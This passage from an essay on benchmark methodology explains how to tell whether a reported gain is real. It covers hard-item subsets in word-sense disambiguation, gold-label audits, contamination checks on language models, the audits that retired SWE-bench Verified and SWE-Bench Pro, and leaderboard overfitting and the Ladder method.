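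Splitting the test by whether the first sense is correct gives a better measure of the bias. ESCHER scored 55.2% on the 2,525 items where the first sense was wrong. By subtraction, it must have scored about 92% on the ambiguous items where the first sense was correct. The 37-point gap fairly measures its weakness because nobody chose the two groups by looking at ESCHER's errors.

Splitting the test set by item properties also changes how some systems rank. Generationary came sixth out of seven on the whole test but second on the 1,138 items whose correct sense never occurs in SemCor, perhaps because of the extra dictionaries. The usual micro-averaged F1 hides such strengths because most items have frequent senses. Maru and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting macro-averaged F1, with each sense as a class. ESCHER scores 80.7% on micro-averaged F1 and 76.4% on macro-averaged F1.

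### The label audit

A good system can also miss an item because the gold label is wrong. Maru and colleagues asked an expert linguist to review the labels of 5,523 items, 500 of which belonged to the hard core. They left out words with a single sense and the one of the five older sets that researchers often use for development.

| Linguist's verdict | Hard core (500 items) | Other items (5,023) |
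|---|---|---|
| Label correct as it stood | 44.6% | 75.4% |
| Another sense is also correct | 20.4% | 8.3% |
| Label wrong | 17.8% | 7.0% |
| No suitable sense in WordNet | 14.2% | 6.1% |
| Word wrongly split or reduced to the wrong base form | 3.0% | 2.9% |

In Maru and colleagues' figures, wrong labels and missing alternatives account for 38% of the hard core, and faults of all kinds together account for 55%. They write, however, that the first two alone account for the majority.

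Because of these faults, a gain on the hard core may not mean that a system has improved. For 160 of the 500 items, the label was wrong or WordNet had no suitable sense. A system scored against the old labels could therefore have gained up to 2.9 points on the reviewed items by giving answers that the linguist considered mistaken. But all seven systems also failed 223 hard items with good labels, so real weaknesses explain at least as much of the hard core as bad labels do.

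The audit also produced a new estimate of human performance. The linguist accepted the existing label, sometimes with an addition, for 91.1% of items, excluding those with technical faults or no suitable sense. Maru and colleagues take this as a ceiling well above the traditional 80%. But the linguist was checking existing labels, and people accept an answer they are shown more readily than they arrive at it unaided. When a second linguist labelled another of their data sets without seeing the first one's answers, the two agreed on 79.6% of items. That set is harder, so the figures are not directly comparable, but I would not treat 91% as settled because it comes from only one reviewer.

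### The corrected sets, and why voting cannot help

After the audit, Maru and colleagues had the same linguist repair the labels. The corrected version of the main test has 4,917 items, all with more than one possible sense. ESCHER's score on these items rose from 78.3% with the old labels to 81.6% with the new ones, and the ranking of the seven systems stayed the same. The linguist also corrected a smaller test on environmental texts, which now has 955 items.

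Maru and colleagues then built a challenge set called 42D, for the 42 subject areas it covers. A program sorted passages from the British National Corpus by subject, and a linguist checked that the top passage for each subject was normal prose and labelled its words. The team kept only the words whose correct sense is not listed first in WordNet and does not appear in SemCor, which left 370 items. ESCHER scored highest, at 54.1%. This result confirms, on new text, the weakness with rare senses that the older test had suggested. It is a poor estimate of how often ESCHER would be wrong on an ordinary page, because the set excludes every common meaning by design.

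Pooling all three sets gives 6,242 items. All seven systems missed the same 476, which form hardEN. The other 5,766 form softEN. Maru and colleagues present hardEN as the next challenge for future systems and say that these systems should not lose accuracy on softEN.

Combining the systems by vote cannot produce a right answer on hardEN, because each system votes for the sense it would have chosen, and none of them chose a correct one. A method that also used each system's second and third choices could, in principle. Giving better systems more weight in the vote raised the score on softEN from ESCHER's 86.8% to 88.3%, but lowered the score on 42D from 54.1% to 48.9%. The majority tends to choose the common meaning, and it outvoted ESCHER on some of the rare meanings that ESCHER had right.

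### What it costs to win hard items

Maru and colleagues next tried to reduce the bias by changing the training data. They used a program that writes example sentences to produce one sentence for every sense, so that rare meanings appeared as often as common ones. They trained ESCHER on these sentences alone, and then on the sentences together with SemCor. Multiplying their percentages by the number of items gives these approximate counts of correct answers:

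| ESCHER's training data | hardEN (476 items) | softEN (5,766 items) | Both (6,242 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemCor only | 0 | 5,005 | 5,005 (80.2%) |
| Generated sentences only | 160 | 3,708 | 3,868 (62.0%) |
| SemCor and generated sentences | 69 | 4,878 | 4,947 (79.3%) |

Training on generated sentences alone gained about 160 hard items but lost about 1,300 others. Adding the generated sentences to SemCor gained about 69 and lost about 127. If a report gave only the hardEN scores, both would look like large improvements, from 0% to 33.6% and 14.5%, respectively.

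Some of this pattern would appear even if the new training data did nothing useful. ESCHER's own errors helped define hardEN, so its score there starts at zero and can only rise. All of its correct answers are in softEN, so any losses must appear there. Retraining ESCHER on SemCor with a different random seed would probably also make it get a few hard items right and a few easy ones wrong, but Maru and colleagues report no such control. The totals in the last column do not have this problem, because nobody selected the full set by ESCHER's results. The total fell by about 58 items when the generated sentences were added to SemCor.

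The mixed training data made ESCHER better at rare meanings, raising its score on 42D from 54.1% to 60.5%. That gain might justify a lower total score for someone building a tool to find unusual uses of words, but probably not for a translation service that mostly handles ordinary prose.

The experiment shows that a system can improve on the hard core while getting worse overall, but not that the field's published progress came about this way. None of the seven systems had got any of the 541 original hard items right, so their earlier gains over one another came from other items. In this experiment, the drop in the overall score revealed the problem. Nibbling misleads readers of a leaderboard when the losses are smaller than the gains, or when they fall on kinds of text that the test leaves out.

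### When a new kind of system arrives

A hard core depends on which systems were used to define it. ConSeC, an extension of ESCHER, came out too late to be one of the seven that defined hardEN. It scored 83.0% on the corrected main test, slightly better than ESCHER, but only 7.4% on hardEN. It resembles ESCHER and mostly fails on the same items.

Language models learn from very different data, and they did much better on hardEN. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, gave models a sentence and the WordNet definitions of one of its words, and asked them to copy out the right definition. They chose the wording of the question on a separate development set. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best among the language models:

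| F1 score | GPT-4o | ConSeC |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected main test (4,917 items) | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| The same test without hardEN items (4,582) | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| hardEN (476) | 45.6 | 7.4 |
| New news items (5,549) | 84.3 | 82.2 |

GPT-4o and ConSeC score nearly the same on the main test, and Meconi and colleagues found no significant difference. By subtraction, 335 of the hardEN items come from the main test. GPT-4o got about 126 more of those right than ConSeC did, but about 160 fewer of the test's other items. A reader who saw only the totals would think the two systems had similar abilities.

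The lead of 38 points on hardEN is still a poor measure of how much better GPT-4o handles difficult words. The way hardEN was built gives any system outside the original seven an advantage, which tends to be larger the more the system differs from them. The smallest model that Meconi and colleagues tested, with about one billion parameters, scored 56.3 on the main test, below the 65.2 it would have scored by always choosing the most frequent sense. Yet it scored 13.9 on hardEN, nearly twice ConSeC's score. Another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 41.4 on hardEN, ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-V3 at 39.5, although DeepSeek-V3 led by 11 points on the main test.

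If GPT-4o had been in the original group, only about 260 of the 476 items would have remained in the hard core, and GPT-4o would have scored zero on them. A fairer split uses a property of the items, such as whether the correct sense is rare, or the failures of older systems outside the comparison. GPT-4o still does well on the first kind of split, scoring 76.8 on 42D against 56.6 for ConSeC. That set excludes senses found in SemCor, which puts systems trained on SemCor at a disadvantage, but this disadvantage reflects a real limit on what those systems can do.

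Language models still have trouble with rare word meanings. Navigli describes a test in which researchers replaced the target word with an invented one and asked models to infer its meaning from the sentence. GPT-4 scored about 56% on this test and about 70% on a standard multiple-choice test with real words. Much of its success therefore seems to depend on having already learned the word.

### Could GPT-4o have seen the answers?

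The test sentences and their gold labels have been public for years, so a language model might have been trained on them. To check this, Meconi and colleagues had an expert label 5,549 words in 1,000 sentences from recent news. GPT-4o scored 84.3 on these new items, two points higher than on the old test. They call this "unequivocal evidence" that contamination does not explain the high scores.

The result does count against heavy contamination. Memorized answers would have helped GPT-4o only on the old test, so its score should have dropped on the new one if the two were equally difficult. But there is no reason to think they were. On the new items, ConSeC lost 0.8 points, Llama-3.3-70B gained 0.1, GPT-4o gained 2.0, gemma-2-9b gained 2.2 and gemma-3-4b gained 5.4. If the new test is easier for GPT-4o by about as much as it is for gemma-3-4b, GPT-4o's old score could be about three points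 too high. If ConSeC is the better guide to difficulty, there is no sign of inflation.

The new set also has limits. Meconi and colleagues explain that its sentences come from the last five years of news, so GPT-4o may have read some of them in training, though without the sense labels. One expert labelled the whole set, and a second checked 200 items. Meconi and colleagues keep the data private so that future models aren't trained on it. This is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to compare the new set's difficulty with the old test's. They also ran each experiment only once.

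Comparing total scores is especially likely to miss memorization in a small, hard part of a test. Suppose GPT-4o had memorized the answers to 70 hard items in the main test that it would otherwise have missed. Its score on the 335 hard items would be 21 points too high, but its total would be only 1.4 points too high, which is less than the differences in difficulty just described. The new set has no counterpart to hardEN, so it can't be used to check the 45.6.

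Memorization still probably doesn't explain most of that score. Phi-3.5-mini and gemma-2-9b came within about four points of GPT-4o on hardEN, and small models generally memorize less. Maru and colleagues also published the answers separately from the sentences, as WordNet codes. The models had to answer with definitions, so a model that had seen the files would still have had to connect each sentence to its code and the code to a definition. Contamination therefore probably contributed little to GPT-4o's overall score, but its effect on the hard items is unknown.

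GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best language models of 2026 score about 92% on the corrected main test, and it corrects the test's labels again. A hard core built from the items these models get wrong would be a different set of items, and its labels would need a new check.

### How to find where a gain came from

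The following procedure requires the old and new systems' answers to every item. Maru and colleagues published these for all seven systems, along with a program that can score any subset of the items. When a developer releases only totals, it is worth asking for the individual answers.

1. **List the items fixed and the items broken.** These are the disagreements that McNemar's test counts. Run the old system again without changes, if possible, to see how many items change sides by themselves.

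2. **Choose the hard part before looking at the new results.** Use a property such as rarity, or the shared failures of earlier systems, leaving out both systems under comparison. If the old system helps define the hard part, it starts at zero there and the new one is bound to look better.

3. **Report the hard part, the rest and the total side by side.** Take the earlier example of a 630-item test on which system B fixes 30 items and breaks 24. Suppose that a group of older systems all missed 48 of the items, and that the changes divide like this:

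| | Items | Fixed | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard part | 48 | 19 | 2 | +17 |
| Rest | 582 | 11 | 22 | −11 |
| Whole test | 630 | 30 | 24 | +6 |

B's one-point overall gain could still be due to chance. But its advantage on the hard items is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.0002). Its losses on the rest could be luck (p = 0.08), though they are large enough to justify testing more ordinary items. B is better at the hard items and may well be worse at the others, which the one-point gain doesn't show.

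4. **Read the changed items.** Sort them by word, topic, source and type of question. If 15 of the 19 fixed items turn on the same word, they are evidence about that word and little else. Check their labels too, since the hard part is where faulty labels collect. It also helps to grade how bad the errors are. In a sample of 400 items, Meconi and colleagues judged 25 of GPT-4o's 70 errors to be serious, compared with 2 of the 35 made by a human expert. The rest were borderline choices between similar definitions. A system that fixes ten borderline items and breaks five obvious ones has gained five items on paper and become less useful.

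5. **Look for losses that the test cannot register.** For each kind of item that the new system fixed, collect ordinary examples in which the old answer was right. If it has learned that *wind* can mean a trend, give it a few dozen weather reports. If it now does worse on those, the benchmark gain came at a price that the benchmark was too narrow to record.

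## Are the hardest items marked correctly?

As systems improve, a growing share of their recorded errors comes from the answer key. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 50 of its gold labels are wrong. If a system never happens to give the wrong answer that a faulty label names, it loses all 50 of those items, however able it is. Ability changes only how many correctly labelled items it misses:

| True accuracy | Correctly labelled items missed | Mislabelled items lost | Faulty labels as a share of recorded errors |
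|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 50 | 12% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The share can rise further when we look only at items that a whole group of systems missed. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 ImageNet images that people have relabelled twice since the original release. The share of wrong labels among the images that every system misses is

θ = πc/f

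where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of mislabelled images that every system misses, and f is the share of all images that every system misses. By the relabelling that Guo mainly relies on, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. All 66 image classifiers missed 3.8% of the images, and 61% of those had a wrong label. These figures imply that about a fifth of the mislabelled images defeated every classifier, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the missed images were what someone collecting hard pictures would want, a correctly labelled single object that no classifier could name.

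The proportion of hard items that are faulty varies between benchmarks. In the 2022 audit of the word-sense hard core, 55% of the reviewed items had some fault. *MMGist* (2026) reports that 12 models all missed 695 of 23,250 questions about images, and that a manual check found 27.8% of those 695 defective. An error rate from one benchmark therefore can't be assumed for another, and each benchmark's hard items need to be checked.

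### When a score is too high to be right

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a system that answers every item correctly scores 95%. A system can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels, and one that has memorized all the labels scores 100%.

In practice the ceiling is an estimate. *TamilEOT* (2026) tests whether software can tell when a telephone speaker has finished talking. It had two automatic sources for each label, which agreed on 62.3% of the test. A listener checked 197 clips and found the labels 99.3% accurate where the sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they did not. The weighted average is 97.1%, so a score of 99% would have been suspicious. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not yet holding it back.

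A score above the ceiling doesn't prove that a system saw the test. Its training data may follow the same faulty labelling rule, or the system may have happened to pick the listed answer where several were defensible. A system can also learn a benchmark's mistakes and still score below the ceiling. A more direct check is to count how often the system's answer matches a label known to be wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this with 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They first had to find the faulty labels, using a model from educational testing:

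P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor c is the chance of matching the label at very low ability, and d is the chance at very high ability. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. When d = 0 fits better, strong models match the label less often than weak ones, which suggests the label is wrong.

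Of the items this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 made these judgements by combining the opinions of several strong models, so both the method and the check could have missed mistakes that strong models share.

Skywork-Reward V2 is a reward model, which scores other models' answers so that developers can train on the scores. On the mislabelled items in benchmarks of preferred answers, its scores matched the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers trained it on 40 million comparisons from public collections, which may have included test items. They may also have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell from the answers alone which explanation was correct.

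Wrong labels can also change how models rank. Guo reports that Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller showed this in a 2021 audit of ten test sets. According to Land and Bikel, Gema and colleagues (2025) found enough errors in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, to change the ranking of language models. But on a set of especially hard ImageNet pictures, Guo's corrected labels moved the top ten models by at most two places. Label errors also spread when people build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel found mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, repeated in later benchmarks.

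### Relabelling the word-sense benchmark

The word-sense test that a linguist corrected in 2022 still contained errors. To look for them, Philippov and colleagues had eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answer all 4,917 items. They flagged 363 items for review because at least six of the eight answers differed from the label.

Three lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each flagged item, without being told the existing label. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the new label. If at least two found no answer possible, or all three chose differently, the item was removed. The lexicographers changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items. The result, called lexEN, has 4,861 items.

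In one sentence, American companies won stakes in two of ten auctioned *fields*. The old label for *fields* was "a piece of land cleared of trees and usually enclosed". All three lexicographers instead chose the sense of a region with something valuable underground, as in an oil field.

Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers against the original labels, the 2022 labels and the lexEN labels:

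| Accuracy on the 4,861 items | Original labels | 2022 labels | lexEN labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

Scores on the older labels understated what the language models could do. The last correction turned 190 of GPT-5.5's recorded errors into correct answers and only 5 of its correct answers into errors. By contrast, SANDWiCH, a specialized word-sense system, led the table on the original labels but trails the best language model by ten points on the newest. It may have learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

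The top three model families are too close to rank. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.4 points (p = 0.20) and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.7 points (p = 0.03). With three comparisons, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.017, so neither lead is significant.

The 363 items are not a random sample, so the 211 changes do not give an error rate for the whole test. The selection also favours language models, because reviewers could change a label only where GPT-5.5 disputed it. Where GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong answer as the label, the label stayed wrong and GPT-5.5 still earns a point. The review screen also highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had found plausible, without identifying the source, and this may have influenced some of the reviewers' choices.

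Philippov and colleagues checked whether the corrections also raised the scores of models outside the flagging panel. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. This makes it unlikely that the new labels merely reflect GPT-5.5's biases, though models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

They also argue that GPT-5.5 can't simply have memorized the old labels, because it would have lost points when those labels changed. This argument is circular for GPT-5.5, because it would not have disputed a wrong label it had memorized, and the item would never have gone to review. Claude Fable 5's gain is better evidence against memorization, but only for the items that GPT-5.5 disputed.

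Many of the items that models still get wrong may have no settled answer. All three lexicographers agreed on a sense for only 35.5% of the 363 items. On the 307 they kept, the three leading models scored between 65% and 68%.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In programming benchmarks, software tests usually serve as the gold label. Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report or request and the code from before the fix. The model writes a change without seeing the tests, and the change is marked correct if every test passes. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 existing problems and kept 500.

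The best score then rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very able solver.

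In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't named in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the task description. One task describes a single missing result in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three separate problems. A further 5.1% had various other faults.

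By these figures, about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were faulty. If all of them were impossible without luck or inside knowledge, and the 362 tasks outside OpenAI's reported audit were sound, an honest and perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best reported score was less than three points below that. The true ceiling could be lower, because some of those 362 tasks may also be faulty. Epoch AI, a research institute, had judged the benchmark's overall error rate relatively low, which can be true even if most of the hard tasks are faulty.

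OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, which involved the software Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A programmer who knew later versions of Django could have done the same, but would also have been using knowledge of the answer.

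To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new code and the lines where it belonged when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the real solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

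This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores or how much of the six-month rise was real. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as that rise, though GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by a lucky guess. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in software development, and it stopped reporting scores. The audit is a reason to distrust small gains near the ceiling.

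### What audits found in its successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The next day a post on LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from the language model Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested behaviour. In one task, the original programmers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their mistaken tests, so passing them required a wrong answer.

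*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026, five months after the recommendation.

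The most thorough repair so far is Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers judged every problem flagged in a final round of AI-assisted audits, and rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks. When they rewrote an instruction, another engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve it from the new text alone. *One to More, More to One* (2026) took a more cautious route, mostly removing tasks that an earlier public audit had faulted. The totals differ widely:

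| Audit | Tasks faulted | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Public audit used in *One to More, More to One* | 112 | 15% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | 249 | 34% |
| Dan and colleagues, repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The last figure is not a count of unsolvable tasks. Dan and colleagues removed 89 tasks and repaired 391. For 223 of the repaired tasks, they changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran more tests than necessary.

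On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, and the weakest of eleven systems solves 87.2%. Faults in the benchmark clearly caused some earlier failures. One task asked models to list installed applications and expected the name "Sample", but its instructions led them to report "Sample.app". No system had passed it. After the instructions were changed to say to drop the ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tested passed. The rise from about 80% to 99% overstates how much the repairs raised a given model's score, because the models and the set of tasks both changed. Some of the clearer instructions may also have made tasks easier.

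Faulty tests can also pass incorrect solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.8% of them. *TestJack* (2026) audited passing runs one by one. It rejected 7.6% of those on SWE-bench Verified, lowering the success rate from 80.5% to 74.4%, and 29.2% of those on SWE-Bench Pro, lowering the rate from 51.4% to 36.4%.

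These adjustments can only lower scores, because *TestJack* audited only passing runs. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the opposite bias, since it looked at tasks that a model often failed. Neither audit gives the score that correct marking would have produced. The 99.4% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro may also be somewhat too high. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks for weak tests but wrote almost no new tests, while OpenAI's engineers had judged weak tests to be the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark.

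Some faults in a benchmark appear only when systems are good enough to run into them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The test's makers eventually corrected 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Some of these problems were found only after scores had approached the maximum.

### How to audit the hard items

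An audit of only the hard items will find many errors but provide little information about the rest of the test. The audit also needs a control sample drawn at random from the other items.

1. As before, choose the hard items by the failures of systems outside the comparison. A simple rule works well. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten best models contradicted the label, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled, against 95% with their statistical method. Then draw the control sample and shuffle the two together, so that reviewers can't tell which items are under suspicion.

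2. Have at least two qualified people answer each item without seeing the gold label or any system's answer. Let them say that several answers fit, or that none does, and decide beforehand how to settle disagreements. Language models can help with the search, but test them on similar material first. Guo used two models as judges and counted a label as wrong when both said so. On one group of images they caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a collection of hard photographs, they caught one of the 14 that a human reviewer found.

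3. Estimate the error rate of each group separately. Take the 630-item test used earlier, with 48 hard items and 582 others. Suppose the reviewers find 18 wrong labels among the hard items and 3 in a random sample of 100 others. Three per cent of 582 is about 17, so the whole test has about 35 wrong labels, and a perfect system would score about 94.4%. The control sample is small, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, which puts the ceiling anywhere between about 89% and 96%. An audit that stopped at the 18 hard items would have put it at 97.1%.

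4. Correct the key and mark every answer again, including those that the old key counted as right. Guo shows how much this matters on the hard ImageNet pictures. Accepting the corrected answers alongside the old ones raised the best model from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the corrected answers, on the pictures that had one, raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model also lost credit for matching wrong labels.

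The same can happen to a reported gain. In the earlier example, system B fixed 30 items and broke 24, for a net gain of 6. Suppose 8 of the items it fixed had wrong labels, and system A had given the right answer on 6 of those. With the corrected key, B has fixed 22 items and broken 30, so its lead of 6 becomes a deficit of 8.

5. On the mislabelled items, count how often each system gives the wrong answer that the old label called for. If one system does so much more often than others of similar ability, look into its training data.

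6. For programming tasks, examine passing solutions as well as failing ones. Run the passing ones against stricter tests, and read the failing ones to see whether they do what the task asked.

7. Publish the verdict on every item, so that others can rescore their own systems and challenge individual decisions. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI released the findings of its two audits but not the labels for each task.

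## Does the gain hold on a newly collected test set?

Even if the labels are correct and the p-value is small, a gain may exist only on the items developers have used to tune their systems. Checking this requires collecting new items in the same way and running the same systems on them.

In *Do people “cheat” by overfitting test data* (2020), Reiter wrote that he suspected overfitting to test data was rife in natural-language processing, and that much of what even prestigious conferences published was scientifically worthless. His example is the E2E challenge, a contest in turning structured data into sentences, whose test set has 630 inputs. A developer can gain a point by finding six inputs that a system handles badly and adjusting the system to suit them. The contest's original entrants could not do this because they had not seen the test data, but everyone who used the set afterwards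 could. Few people would do it on purpose, but trying several models on the test data and keeping the best has much the same effect, and a researcher may do that without noticing.

### How much luck a test set allows

Suppose that k systems already exist when someone draws n test items at random. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one score is off by more than ε. Adding up the chances for all k systems gives at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). If we set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε, we get

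ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the k scores is off by more than ε. For 1,000 systems and δ = 0.05, ε is 2.3 points on a test of 10,000 items and 9.2 points on a test of 630. These are upper limits, and typical errors are smaller. The number of systems matters little because it enters the formula for ε through a logarithm. With a million systems, the limit on 10,000 items rises only to 3.0 points.

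The formula no longer applies once developers use their scores to build the next system. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much more a score can then overstate ability, using an attack that requires no skill at the task. The hidden answers are n yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits k answer sheets filled in by coin flips, keeps the sheets that score at least 50%, and answers each item by a majority vote of the kept sheets.

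A kept sheet beats 50% by about 0.4/√n on average. That excess is pure luck, but it is luck on these particular items, and the vote adds it up across hundreds of sheets. A normal approximation gives the following results, in percentage points:

| Sheets submitted | 630 items: limit for fixed systems | 630 items: gain from the vote | 10,000 items: limit for fixed systems | 10,000 items: gain from the vote |
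|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 26 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 49 | 2.5 | 21 |

After 10,000 submissions, the attacker has nearly all the correct answers to the smaller test. On new items, the same method would score 50%. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which were used to compute the leaderboard score. The final set of answers scored well above chance on those 4,000 and about 50% on the rest.

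### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder method, limits what a leaderboard publishes. It compares each new submission's score with the best score so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin η, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, and the developer learns only that the submission did not beat that score by η.

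Scores run from 0 to 1, so there can be only about 1/η improvements, which limits the number of possible sequences of published scores. For a given developer, each possible sequence determines which systems they submit. We can therefore list every system that could arise and apply the formula for fixed systems to the whole list. The error in the best score is then of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions, k, whereas in the coin-flip attack on an ordinary leaderboard the error grows with √k.

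This guarantee is loose. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, the expression comes to about 12 points, before any constant factor. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) with a randomized version. A contestant with many accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

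In practice, the Ladder changes little when nobody is trying to game the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version that sets its own margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. The ranking was close to Kaggle's, with a few small changes in the top ten. They also point out that researchers are in effect already following the Ladder if they use a test set only to check whether a new system is well above the previous best. This may be one reason old benchmarks have remained reliable.

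### Telling overfitting from a harder test

When a system does worse on a new test set, the drop has three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on old-style items) + (true accuracy on old-style items − true accuracy on new-style items) + (true accuracy on new-style items − new score)

The first part of the drop includes any adaptive overfitting. The second is distribution shift, meaning that the old and new items differ in kind. The third is chance in which new items were drawn, which changes the score by at most about a point either way with 10,000 items. Nobody can observe a system's true accuracy on either kind of item, so the drop for one system does not show how much is due to overfitting.

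Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested many systems from different years to find out why scores drop on a new test. If later systems led only because they had been tuned to the old test, their lead should disappear on the new one, and a plot of new scores against old ones would flatten at the top. If scores drop only because the new items are harder, every system should score lower, but the better systems should stay ahead.

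The main replications came out as follows:

| Benchmark | New test | Change in score | Did the ranking hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 2,000 new images | Down 3 to 15 points | Almost entirely |
| ImageNet | 10,000 new images | Down 11 to 14 points | Almost entirely |
| 120 Kaggle contests | The part of the test data kept private until the end | Mostly small; about 1 point among top entries | Not studied |
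| SQuAD (reading) | 7,938 new questions on Wikipedia | 1.5 F1 points different on average | Largely |
| CoNLL-2003 (finding names in news) | News from 2020 | F1 between 20% lower and 1% higher | Only partly |

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by collecting new images from the original sources and repeating the original labelling procedures. The model with the highest accuracy on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new one, and from first place to third. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% but stayed in 64th place. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10.

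A slope above 1 is not enough to rule out overfitting. A harder test can produce one by itself, because good systems have little room left to differ on an easy test. Recht and colleagues found that the scores fit a line better on a probit scale, which converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. On that scale, comparing the best CIFAR-10 model with one of the weakest gives a slope of about 1.0, and a similar pair on ImageNet gives 0.97. I think the later models lost about as much as the earlier ones on this scale, rather than becoming more robust. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot detect overfitting that lowers every model's new score by the same amount.

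They think slightly harder pictures explain most of the drop. Online workers had looked at grids of candidate pictures and selected those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues used the share of workers who selected each picture to build three versions of the new ImageNet test, all correctly labelled:

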